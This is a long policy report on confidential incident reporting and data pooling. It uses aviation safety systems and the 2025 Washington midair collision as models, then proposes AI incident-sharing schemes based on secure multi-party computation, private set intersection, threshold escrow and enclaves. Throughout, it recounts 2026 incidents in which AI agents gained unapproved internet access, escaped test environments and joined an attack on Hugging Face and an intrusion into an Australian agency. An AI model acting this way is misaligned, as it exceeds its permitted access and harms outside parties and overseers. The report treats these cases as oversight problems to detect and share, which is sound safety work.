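An FAA circular sets out when a report protects its author. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the qualifications or competence to hold the licence.
- The FAA has not found the person guilty of another violation in an enforcement case in the previous five years.
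- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned of it or should have.

A separate federal regulation forbids the FAA to use the report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement case, with the same exceptions for accidents and crimes. The returned strip is still valuable because the FAA can build a case from radar records or another witness. A pilot who fears that a controller noticed a mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it promptly.

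The protection binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an airline from dismissing a pilot. Many airlines offer their own protection through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee with members from management, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept each ASAP report, and the airline cannot discipline anyone on the basis of an accepted report. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve gross negligence, crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification.

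### What the reports can and cannot measure

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA ASRS's *CALLBACK*. It has issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Most reports therefore never lead to an urgent warning and instead become material for research and training.

The system received 2,568 reports in March 1996. The monthly total has since grown about fourfold, but flying has not become four times as dangerous. Pilots and controllers can now send reports to NASA through their employers' schemes, which makes filing easier, and more of them may know about the protection. Because reporting is voluntary, a rising total may reflect more danger, more trust or a better form. Airline pilots sent 71% of the reports in March 1996 and controllers sent 3%, but these shares don't show how often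 either group makes mistakes.

NASA's alerts also have no legal force. They go to organisations with the authority to act, which evaluate them and may do nothing. But people might be less willing to report to NASA if they feared it would issue orders.

### How competing airlines pool their flight data

Aviation has a second arrangement that depends much less on people choosing to report. Airlines and other operators give data to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, removes the identifying details, pools the data and gives members the results. ASIAS can draw on recorded data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million, as well as hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers.

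A member airline can compare its rate of an event, such as collision warnings per 10,000 flights, with the rate across the pooled data. It cannot look up a named competitor, and no airline can use the system to advertise that a rival is less safe. Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

The secrecy that attracts members also limits what outsiders can learn. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask ASIAS only for information related to specific American airline accidents. The programme's executive board must approve each request, and the investigators need its approval again before they publish anything.

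Supporters can point out that, before January 2025, American airlines had gone almost 16 years without a crash that killed dozens of people. Reporting and pooled data presumably helped, but so did better cockpit warnings, training and aircraft, and nobody can say precisely how many accidents each prevented.

### The collision near Washington in January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land at Reagan National, the airport named in the pilot's report nine months earlier. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac that ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. Even if a helicopter kept to the route's 200-foot limit and stayed over the river's eastern shore, a landing aircraft would pass only about 75 feet above it.

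Investigators learned from ASIAS that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. Most were not near collisions. Pilots often had the other aircraft in sight and were allowed to keep clear of it by eye. But in 85 of the encounters, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other.

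Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that the early and later estimates conflicted. The NTSB set up a group to establish what data had existed and who could see them. The group found evidence of encounters near the airport.

| Source | What it contained | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's ASRS | 33 reports of close calls, 1988–2024 | Anyone |
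| FAA database of near midair collisions | 30 reports, 1987–March 2021 | Anyone, but the FAA stopped updating it in 2021 |
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | 85 reports of close calls, February 2020–October 2024 | The airlines concerned, and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 reports of close calls, January 2011–August 2023 | The FAA and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 reports of close calls, March 2013–March 2024 | The FAA and ASIAS |
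| FAA flight-path records | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018–February 2025 | The FAA |
| FAA system that scores encounters by risk | 874 flagged events of all kinds, June 2022–May 2025 | The FAA and ASIAS |
| Army safety system | No near misses | The Army |

The reports badly understate the problem. ASRS received fewer than one report a year about close calls with helicopters near the airport, while radar recorded hundreds of encounters a month under the loosest definition. Reports in different systems may also describe the same event, so adding up the rows could count one event more than once, the same error as in circular reporting.

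The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of this evidence. Its reviewers examined the events flagged by the risk-scoring system mainly to check whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision. The FAA had not used its flight-path records to count close encounters or to find helicopters above their height limit. It also had no standard definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or years.

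PSA Airlines saw its own pilots' reports and the ASIAS results, which arrived three to six months late. It did not have the radar data on close encounters and did not identify a heightened risk. The Army was not a member of ASIAS, and the pilots in its brigade had filed no hazard reports in the previous year.

The pooled data could even have been reassuring. Aircraft near Reagan National received 13.9 automatic instructions to avoid a collision per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the equipment does not issue these instructions when an aircraft is descending below 900 feet, and the helicopter route crossed the approach below that height. ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges further out, but its data captured very little of the risk close to the runway. About half the airliners using the airport were not set up to record the milder alerts that still work at low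 altitude.

Some controllers and helicopter operators had understood the danger anyway. After an airliner and a military helicopter nearly collided in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing that stretch of Route 4. The FAA did not adopt the idea, and members recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground, and the chart's specification had no provision for them.

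The NTSB also found that some air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One specialist refused to speak to investigators until her retirement was final. Controllers did feel comfortable using their confidential scheme, so they may have trusted it more than they trusted their managers, but the scheme could not make those managers act.

Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes the investigators' finding on the probable cause, which includes the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. Secrecy played a smaller part. It kept useful evidence from PSA, but the FAA could have closed the route and had more evidence than anyone else. As with the 2009 airliner plot, the government had collected the information, but nobody made sure that it led to a decision.

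The helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft kept setting off collision warnings in airliners. Telling them would have been an easy improvement, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such events. It also wants the FAA to define a close encounter and publish a database of them.

### What a scheme for AI could add

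For weeks, OpenAI's security leaders did not know that the company's agents had internet access. A neutral body that accepted reports from individual employees might have shortened that time, but an exchange between companies could not have.

If a member of the team that noticed the access in late May 2026 had filed a report, an analyst would have called with questions and could then have warned OpenAI's security leaders. The same body could have passed an anonymous warning to other developers, including Anthropic. The best argument for copying ASRS is that no other type of hub is designed to get around a failure of communication inside a company.

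Confidential reporting depends on employees recognising that an event is worth reporting. OpenAI's on-call staff examined the alert of 27 June and saw no need to stop the test, so they might not have reported the alert either. People in aviation have had decades to learn what a near miss looks like. An AI scheme would need a short list of reportable events, perhaps starting with any case of an agent reaching a system it should not be able to reach.

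The incentives are different too. A pilot who reports a mistake is protected from a penalty they personally face. AI researchers have no licence to lose and would gain little from a promise that the government won't fine them. They are more likely to worry about being fired or sued over confidential information. United's pilots could describe a confusing chart without giving away anything valuable, whereas an AI researcher may have to describe an unreleased model.

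An employer could often guess who wrote a report, because only a handful of people may know about an incident. Outsiders could guess the company, because there are few frontier developers. NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but an AI body would have to hold back more detail or wait longer before publishing, which would make its warnings less useful.

### Whether staff or companies should report

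Companies could instead share data automatically, as airlines do through ASIAS. Each developer might send a neutral analyst its records of agents that evaded monitoring or left their test environment, along with its total number of agent runs. The analyst could calculate the group's overall rate of these incidents, and each company could compare its own rate with it. The results would still depend on each company's monitors, but not on employees' willingness to report.

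Such a scheme would need common definitions before it could count incidents. Companies would also have to report how much they had monitored, or the developer with the weakest monitoring would seem to have the fewest incidents. The collision warnings near Washington were misleading for much the same reason. Pooling would also hide the source of the data far less well with six companies than with 45 airlines.

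Aviation collects both individual reports and company data, and AI probably should too. Individual reports can reveal a hazard that managers have missed or would prefer not to discuss, and company data can show how common it is. If only companies reported, the hub would miss any hazard that their internal communications failed to pass on.

Current proposals for AI, including the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary channels, mostly concern companies. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues wanted "dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing incident reports and security lessons among AI labs, industry and government. Either a neutral body or an ISAC could run such systems. The White House task force's planned early-warning system resembles the FAA's first scheme more than NASA's, because a regulator helps lead the task force.

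There is no obvious candidate for NASA's role. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has technical staff and no power to punish, but companies may trust it less if Congress makes its tests compulsory. METR is independent of government, but the companies decide how much access it gets. The 1975 arrangement suggests that a regulator could fund the scheme and promise not to use the reports, while an organisation with its own reputation to protect ran it.

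### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 showed why an employee who deals with outside safety researchers may fear dismissal. News emerged on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, whose researchers OpenAI had invited to examine the incident.

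OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. OpenAI's public statement said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company had not disclosed the specific reasons.

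Korbak's account conflicts with this. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave, orally and not in writing, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang reported a different reason, that Wang had opened an executive's email. Wang said the company had granted that access for recruiting and had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

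In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied leaking to The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access, and wrote that current employees were afraid to speak up.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have evidence of serious breaches that it cannot publish without revealing more confidential information, and a company has to be able to discipline people who mishandle secrets. But other employees cannot see that evidence either, and those who believe Korbak's account may decide that even authorised contact with an outside evaluator is risky.

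ASRS's protection would not have settled the OpenAI dispute, because it restrains the regulator, not the employer. An ASAP committee comes closer, since management would have to persuade a union representative and an official that a report fell outside the rules. But it mainly protects people who admit their own inadvertent mistakes, and the OpenAI dispute is about the handling of company information. An AI scheme would need a rule stating in advance what staff may tell the neutral body, and someone other than the employer to decide whether they had followed it. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for American railways, in which participating companies agree not to discipline staff for the close calls they report, with some exceptions. AI developers could sign a similar agreement without a new law.

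## The case for cryptographic aggregation

An ISAC's analysts, a fusion centre's staff and NASA's specialists all read the reports they receive, so contributors have to trust them. Secure multi-party computation lets participants combine information without showing it to anyone. Each participant enters a private number or list, their computers exchange messages that look like random noise, and everyone gets the result they agreed to compute, such as a total or a list of matches. If nobody else sees the inputs, contributors need not worry that the hub will leak them, lose them to a hacker or hand them to a regulator.

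The method can also make a lot of negotiation unnecessary. Companies that give their data to a central office must first agree who may see it and who is responsible if it leaks. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes how Danish farmers and a sugar company avoided that negotiation in 2008 because nobody needed to see the data. This might appeal to the Frontier Model Forum, which spent a year working out what its members could tell one another.

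### Adding three counts in secret

Suppose three labs want to know how many times their agents escaped from test environments in total last quarter. Lab A counted 3 escapes, Lab B none and Lab C 5. They agree to work modulo 100, so they keep only the last two digits of any sum, and 203 becomes 3.

Each lab splits its count into three shares. It picks two of them at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to the count. It then keeps one share and sends one to each of the other labs.

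| | Share for Lab A | Share for Lab B | Share for Lab C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's count | 41 | 77 | 85 | 3 |
| Lab B's count | 12 | 60 | 28 | 0 |
| Lab C's count | 90 | 33 | 82 | 5 |
| Column total modulo 100 | 43 | 70 | 95 | 8 |

Each lab adds up the column of shares it holds and announces only the column total. The three totals add up to 208, so the answer is 8.

Lab B has received one of Lab A's shares, the 77. Even if it also saw the 41, the remaining share could be any number from 0 to 99, and so could Lab A's count. The outcome is the same as if the labs had given their counts to a trusted accountant who announced only the total and kept no record of the individual counts.

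The total still reveals some information about the individual counts. Lab A can subtract its own 3 from 8 and learn that the other two labs had 5 escapes between them. If Labs A and B share their counts, they can subtract 3 and 0 and learn that Lab C had exactly 5. A total of zero would have revealed every lab's count without any collusion.

The method allows these inferences. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) defines a computation as secure if each party learns nothing beyond its own input and output and what it can work out from them. In a small group, that can be a lot. The labs could reveal less by computing only whether the total had reached some level, say 5. If it had, Lab A would learn only that the others had at least 2 escapes between them.

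### How many participants may cheat

Every protocol assumes something about how participants will behave. Semi-honest participants follow the instructions but may study every message they receive for clues. Malicious participants may do anything, as *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) explains. The scheme above is safe only with semi-honest labs. If Lab B announced a column total of 80 instead of 70, the answer would be 18 and nobody could detect the error. Stronger protocols attach a secret code to each share so that a changed share fails a check, but they need more computing and messages.

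Cryptography also requires participants to trust that only a limited number of them will collude, instead of trusting one hub. In the example, rebuilding a count takes all three shares. A scheme can instead let any two of three computers rebuild it. The system then keeps running if one computer fails, but two dishonest operators can read everything.

Sharing control among several organisations may reassure contributors less than supporters expect. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) argue that people don't easily trust a collective, because it is hard to say who is accountable when something goes wrong. They preferred to put one named organisation in charge of their own system. Rival AI companies might feel differently if each ran one of the computers, because an honest company would know that at least one participant, itself, was not colluding.

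### Combining likelihood ratios

Providers can also use a secret sum to do the calculation from the worked example at the start, in which four providers' findings raised the probability of a split weapons project from 1% to 72%. This works because multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms. A likelihood ratio of 4 doubles the odds twice, so each of the four providers enters 2. The total is 8 doublings, or a ratio of 256, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 256 to 99. The fifth provider, whose empty search halved the odds, enters −1, or 99 in the modulo-100 scheme. The total falls to 7 and the probability to 56%.

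But when reports are added up in secret, nobody can notice that all four providers were repeating one tip, so circular reporting becomes harder to catch. Giving each source a permanent code, which could have helped with Curveball, would let the computation count each tip only once, as long as the contributors knew where their tips came from.

The providers would also have to establish that they were all talking about the same customer.

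### Finding the accounts that two firms both flagged

Private set intersection lets two firms find the entries that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Comparing hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the entries can expose the full lists. If the entries are IPv4 addresses, there are only about 4.3 billion possibilities, so either firm could hash them all and decode the other's list.

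A common solution is for each firm to add its own secret. This works because raising a number to the third power and then the fifth gives the same result as doing it in the other order. Suppose a public rule turns each flagged account into a number, and the firms keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. Firm A's accounts are 2 and 3, and its secret power is 3. Firm B's accounts are 2 and 6, and its secret power is 5.

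1. Firm A raises its numbers to the third power, which gives 8 and 4, and sends them to Firm B.
2. Firm B raises those to the fifth power and returns 16 and 12 in the same order.
3. Firm B raises its own numbers to the fifth power, which gives 9 and 2, and sends them to Firm A in shuffled order.
4. Firm A raises those to the third power and gets 16 and 8.

The number 16 is on both lists, so Firm A knows that Firm B has also flagged Firm A's first account. It learns only that Firm B's other account exists. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards from an 8 to the original 2.

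This method suits warning signs that are short and exact, such as stolen API keys, payment cards and server names. After Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's server in July 2026, the two companies could have matched it this way even while dealing with each other only as customer and supplier. Companies looking for distillation could check whether they had the same payment cards on file without revealing their other customers.

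Current tools for detecting misuse leave a gap that cryptographic aggregation could help fill. *Magnet* (2026) addresses harmful projects that an attacker spreads over many sessions, none of which looks harmful by itself. It links the sessions by user ID and assumes that the attacker does not split the work across accounts. That assumption fails when an attacker uses several providers, because the attacker will have a separate account with each.

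Exact matching also fails if the attacker uses a new card for each provider. And a dishonest firm can fill its list with guesses, such as the email addresses of a rival's best-known customers, to learn which of them the rival has flagged. Members could limit the length of lists or require proof that an entry came from a real investigation.

Prompts are harder to match than card numbers because an attacker can reword them. *BinaryShield* (2025) describes a system that turns malicious prompts into fingerprints that a provider can compare without exposing the originals. In its example, one cloud provider runs AI services for two business customers and must keep their data apart. The fingerprints let it see that the same attacker is targeting both. Comparing fingerprints within one provider is much easier than exchanging them between rivals.

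### A report that opens only when a second one matches

Threshold escrow keeps a report locked until a set number of other reports match it. Callisto, an American non-profit, uses it to help survivors of sexual assault at universities find out whether someone else has named the same person. Many survivors are unwilling to be the first to accuse someone, and a company may be similarly reluctant to report a customer on weak evidence.

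Rajan and colleagues explain how the system locks a report.

A survivor enters something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a social media address. The survivor's computer and a key server together turn it into a long random-looking number. The server does not see the address, but the same address always produces the same number.

The survivor's computer derives a straight line from that number. It encrypts the report using the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis as the key. It then stores the encrypted report with a single point on the line, and the point's horizontal position depends on who the survivor is. The point is encrypted separately, and only a lawyer working with Callisto can decrypt it.

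Suppose the line is y = 7x + 20, so the key is 20. The first survivor's position is 2, which gives the point (2, 34). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so it does not reveal the key. A second survivor, whose position is 5, names the same person, which adds the point (5, 55). Only one line passes through both points. Its slope is 21 divided by 3, or 7, and it crosses the y-axis at 20, which is the key. The lawyer can now open both reports.

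If the first survivor files a second report about the same person, it produces the same point again and does not open either report. This prevents one form of circular reporting, as long as nobody has two accounts. The designers could also require three matching reports by using a curve that takes three points to determine.

The key server is the main weak point. A thief who stole its secret could test possible names against the database until one matched. Callisto's design therefore splits the secret between two servers with different administrators and limits how fast anyone can query them.

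An AI provider could file a locked report about a payment card or a company that it only mildly suspected. If no other provider filed a matching report, nobody would read it, which would protect the provider's methods and an innocent customer. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes a version that also protects the accused and makes false accusations traceable. Escrow could also help staff within one company who would speak up about an incident only after learning that a colleague had seen it.

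The drawback is that a single report stays locked, no matter how serious it is. If the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' internet access in May 2026 had filed its observation in escrow and no other team had done the same, the report would have stayed unread throughout the attack on Hugging Face.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

None of these methods works well for capability findings, because the findings have no identifier like a card number to match, and counting them provides little information. Another developer can check a finding only by running the same sensitive test.

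Secure hardware may help. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's owner and produces a certificate showing which program it ran. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. They put a model and a set of biology questions into an enclave, which ran only code that both Anthropic and the Institute had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours.

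The trial showed that the procedure works, but neither the model nor the questions were secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards. A frontier model would need many connected processors, all with the same protection.

Bogetoft and colleagues doubt that secure hardware solves the problem of trust. Somebody still has to install the machine, update it and back it up, and it holds everyone's data in readable form, which makes it a single target. They would rather each participant in a multi-party computation used such hardware to protect its own computer. Rajan and colleagues criticise a rival escrow design because, as they understand it, updating the software in its enclaves would leave the system unable to match old reports.

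A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without saying which is red. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and you say whether the balls were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would be right half the time by luck, and the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million.

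Digital versions replace the balls with mathematical challenges. A developer could publish a sealed fingerprint of a model and later prove that this exact model scored below a danger level on an agreed test, without revealing the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) cites work on audits that reveal neither the data nor the model. Proving this for a large model takes far more computing than running the test, so for now the method suits smaller claims, such as that a fixed log contains a certain server name.

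| Warning sign | Method | What the other parties learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents that escaped a test environment | Secret sum | The total |
| Stolen API key, payment card or server name | Private set intersection | The entries on both lists |
| Weak suspicion about a particular customer | Threshold escrow | Nothing until another report matches |
| Dangerous ability in an unreleased model | Secure hardware | The test result |
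| Claim about a fixed log or model | Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the claim is true |

The components therefore exist, but no frontier developers are publicly known to pool warning signs this way. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed privacy-preserving incident sharing as a project for someone to take on.

### Why noise does not rescue a total from six firms

The usual defence against subtraction is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result before anyone sees it. The noise has to be large enough that changing one contributor's input hardly alters the probability of any result. A number called epsilon limits that change. If epsilon is 1, changing one contributor's input can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7.

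The standard method scales the noise to the most any one contributor could change the total, divided by epsilon. Suppose the six members of the Frontier Model Forum each report between 0 and 10 escapes, and epsilon is 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 14. If the true total is 8, the published figure could easily be −6 or 22, and it would be off by more than 8 about 45% of the time. If 1,200 firms had escapes at the same rate, the total would be 1,600, and the same noise would typically change it by less than 1%.

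The firms could hide only single incidents, which needs a tenth of the noise and leaves a usable total. But that mainly protects a firm with one incident to hide. For a firm with five, the factor of 2.7 compounds to 148, which is hardly any protection. The Forum's members would have to choose between keeping their own counts private and getting a total accurate enough to help them judge the danger.

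### The Danish beet auction and its Estonian successor

The best evidence on multi-party computation in practice comes from outside AI. Danish farmers needed a contract to sell sugar beet to Danisco, the country's only processor. After the EU cut its support for the crop, the farmers needed a national market to trade these contracts. A farmer's bid would show how productive the farm was, and Danisco might have used that in later price negotiations. But Danisco also administered the contracts, so the farmers could not run the market without it.

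Bogetoft and colleagues considered a simpler system that would have hidden who made each bid. But even unsigned bids show how much farmers would trade at other prices, which a monopolist would like to know. An unsigned evaluation result has the same problem if it reveals how capable a rival's model is.

On 14 January 2008, Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that had built the system acted jointly as the auctioneer. The 1,229 bidders entered how much they would buy or sell at up to 4,000 prices, and software in their browsers split and encrypted the figures. Each of the three parties then started its own laptop with a USB stick and a password. The laptops compared total supply with total demand at a middle price, discarded half of the prices and repeated this about 12 times until they found the price at which supply matched demand. The bidders traded about 25,000 tons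 of production rights.

The organisers assumed semi-honest behaviour and did nothing to stop bidders from cheating. That was reasonable because a farmer who entered a false bid might have had to trade at a bad price, whereas a lab that enters a false count of escapes loses nothing. In a survey, 78% of the farmers who responded said keeping their bids confidential was important. *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (Talviste, 2015) reports that the whole computation took about 30 minutes and that Denmark used the system again in later years.

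Talviste also describes a less successful project. In 2011 an Estonian association of technology companies used multi-party computation to compare members' profits, labour costs and exports. Three companies hosted the servers, but for lack of resources the same person administered all three and could have reconstructed the secret figures. The association ran the system twice. Its board then decided members did not need the extra privacy and went back to a more open way of collecting the figures.

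The mathematics was sound in both countries, but a staffing decision removed the Estonian system's main protection, and contributors could not have seen this from their screens. An AI hub with servers at three companies would need someone to check that a separate team controlled each server.

### Boston's wage study

In Boston, more than a hundred employers have used the method to measure pay gaps. Businesses had promised the Boston Women's Workforce Council their salary data, but they feared legal trouble if it leaked, and nobody would hold it. Boston University offered a way to add up the figures without seeing them.

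Each company adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals, as Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains. It sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to a separate organisation, which sends the university only their sum. The university subtracts that sum from the sum of the disguised totals to get the combined pay for each group of workers. In 2017 the study covered 114 companies and 166,705 employees, about 16% of the area's workforce, according to *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues.

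Getting the system into use was harder than the cryptography. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues found in *PETs in Practice* (2024) that the project took two years to launch, largely because the university had to explain the method to nervous companies and make it work with ordinary browsers and spreadsheets. The university and the council could in theory combine their files and read any company's data. They rely on their reputations and the legal trouble they would face to convince companies that they won't. The council must also settle all its questions before each two-week session begins, because nobody can add one halfway through.

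Mistakes are hard to fix. A company can correct and resubmit its own figures during the session, but only if it notices the error. Lapets and colleagues warn that a wrong entry distorts the overall result and often can't be undone, because nobody can look through the entries for one that seems odd.

The team had a near failure in a sister project, in which nine companies reported their spending with minority-owned businesses. One company's figure exceeded the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. The team rebuilt everyone's shares in a larger number system without opening them. In doing so, it learned that this company's figure was above the limit, a small leak of information that public earnings reports would have revealed anyway.

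Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reported another round of results from the wage study, and by 2025 the university was extending the system to all of Massachusetts. A new state law requires employers with at least 100 staff to submit wage data, so the larger version will not depend on volunteers.

### MIT's study of cyber losses

The SCRAM project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is closer to AI in subject and scale. Companies rarely admit how much a cyberattack has cost them. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that they had often refused to give such figures to a trusted third party, because hackers might steal them or somebody might release them by accident.

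SCRAM let large companies submit encrypted records of their losses over two years and of the defensive failures behind them. It computed an encrypted answer from those records, and each company then had to use its own key to help unlock it, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments*. This gives every contributor a veto, but it also lets one company that changes its mind block the result for the others.

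*SCRAM* (Vaikuntanathan, Weitzner, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports six firms and 49 incidents, while Security Magazine's *MIT launches SCRAM, a tool to help enterprise security prioritize investments* (2020) reports seven and 50. The difference hardly affects the findings, but it would matter for privacy, because anyone with loss totals for the first six firms and for all seven could subtract one from the other to learn the seventh firm's losses.

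Many of the companies MIT approached were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing, according to Vumetric's 2020 reprint of the Help Net Security article. Strong secrecy evidently was not enough to persuade them. The research has continued, and *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, uses secure computation to estimate a company's risk from how its defences differ from those of its peers.

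### Satellites that might collide

Satellite operators often refuse to reveal their satellites' exact paths, which makes collisions harder to predict. In 2014 the research organisation RAND proposed that they use multi-party computation to calculate the risk. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, built a system in which two operators enter their satellites' secret paths and learn the probability of a collision. It does not assume that either operator is honest. The calculation involves a complicated triple integral, which is much harder to compute than a sum, but it takes only a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

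This model is attractive for AI because it produces an alarm about one event, and both parties have a strong reason to want that alarm. Two operators that learn of a likely collision also know to move a satellite. But the idea is still at the research stage, and researchers were still building basic parts twelve years after RAND's proposal. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) extends a newer system with a way to estimate a satellite's position between two recorded points.

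### Callisto in use

Callisto has run its matching system for real users for years, but the most important step is still manual. Lawyers check each report before they put survivors in touch, because assailants often enter their own social media details to find out whether anyone has named them (Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, 2026). Other people have tried to run up the charity's costs by uploading terabytes of files, so it no longer accepts attachments. A hub for AI warnings could expect similar probing from attackers who wanted to know whether a provider had noticed them.

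Matches depend heavily on how many people take part. Callisto reported that 15% of the records in its escrow matched in the 2017–18 academic year, when it worked through individual universities. In October 2023 it opened the system to anyone with an American university email address. According to DLaw Group's *Callisto*, about one in 40 survivors have matched since opting in. The first figure counts records and the second counts survivors, but users spread across the country are probably less likely to match than users on a few campuses. If two AI companies have evidence about the same attacker and each has a 50% chance of belonging to a scheme, there is only about a 25% chance that both do.

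The charity also nearly closed. In September 2024 Callisto announced that it needed $1 million, stopped accepting new accounts and warned that it might have to delete its data. Donations kept it open, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Callisto Vault* listed it as active in March 2026. Because a report may wait years for a match, an escrow is useful only while it keeps running.

### What the mathematics cannot check

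All these methods protect numbers only after someone has entered them. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* treats risks in the input data as separate from risks during the computation. If Lab C in the first example enters 0 instead of 5, the total becomes 3, and Lab A concludes that the others had no escapes. Lab C can add its hidden 5 to get the real total of 8. It ends up better informed than the honest labs, even if the protocol is secure against malicious participants. Whether rivals would be tempted to do this depends on incentives that cryptography does not change.

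Honest companies can also mean different things by the same word. One lab might count the attack on Hugging Face, which some 700 agents joined, as one escape, while another might count it as 700. In the modulo-100 scheme, an entry of 700 would add nothing to the total, and the labs might not notice. The companies in MIT's study all said that they blocked access to unauthorised ports, the numbered channels through which computers accept connections. But they suffered heavy losses from attacks through such ports, so their answers must have described their policies more accurately than the actual state of their networks. An analyst who could read the entries might have asked about the discrepancy.

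A zero reported in secret is especially hard to interpret, because the lab may not have looked for warning signs or the person reporting may not have heard about them. In June 2026, OpenAI's security leaders could have entered zero in good faith because they did not yet know that agents had reached the internet.

Finally, a secret sum doesn't let anyone follow up on individual reports. NASA's analysts can call a pilot to ask what happened, and Hugging Face and OpenAI solved their case by comparing details. But if a secret sum shows eight escapes, the labs still don't know which models were involved, how the agents got out or whether the same flaw was responsible each time. To find out, somebody has to give up some secrecy. Threshold escrow allows for this, since a lawyer reads the reports once they match and can question the people who wrote them, but contributors then have to trust the lawyer.

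## Can the same arrangements work between rival states?

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents obtained non-public information from an Australian government agency, and the company did not tell the government until September. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. If a Chinese ministry had found the same agents in its network, it might have concluded that the United States was spying, and might have retaliated before anyone established that the intrusion was an accident.

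A prompt warning could prevent that, but a state that sends one has less protection than a company. No court can make both Washington and Beijing keep a promise about how they use a warning. The two governments also routinely spy on each other, so each must assume the other's intelligence officers will read whatever it sends.

A warning between states may give away more than one between companies. Suppose American spies see an AI agent escape from a test inside a Chinese lab. If Washington tells Beijing, it reveals that it has penetrated the lab's network and will probably lose that access. If Washington warns about an American model, it tells a rival's armed forces what the model can do.

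Rival states have nevertheless exchanged warnings about reactors, missiles and diseases for decades.

### The nuclear accident convention

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away and Swedish diplomats had asked for an explanation. Five months after the explosion, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

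The duty to notify applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or probably will, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency what happened, when and exactly where. It then adds other facts as it learns them:

- the facility involved
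- the known or assumed cause
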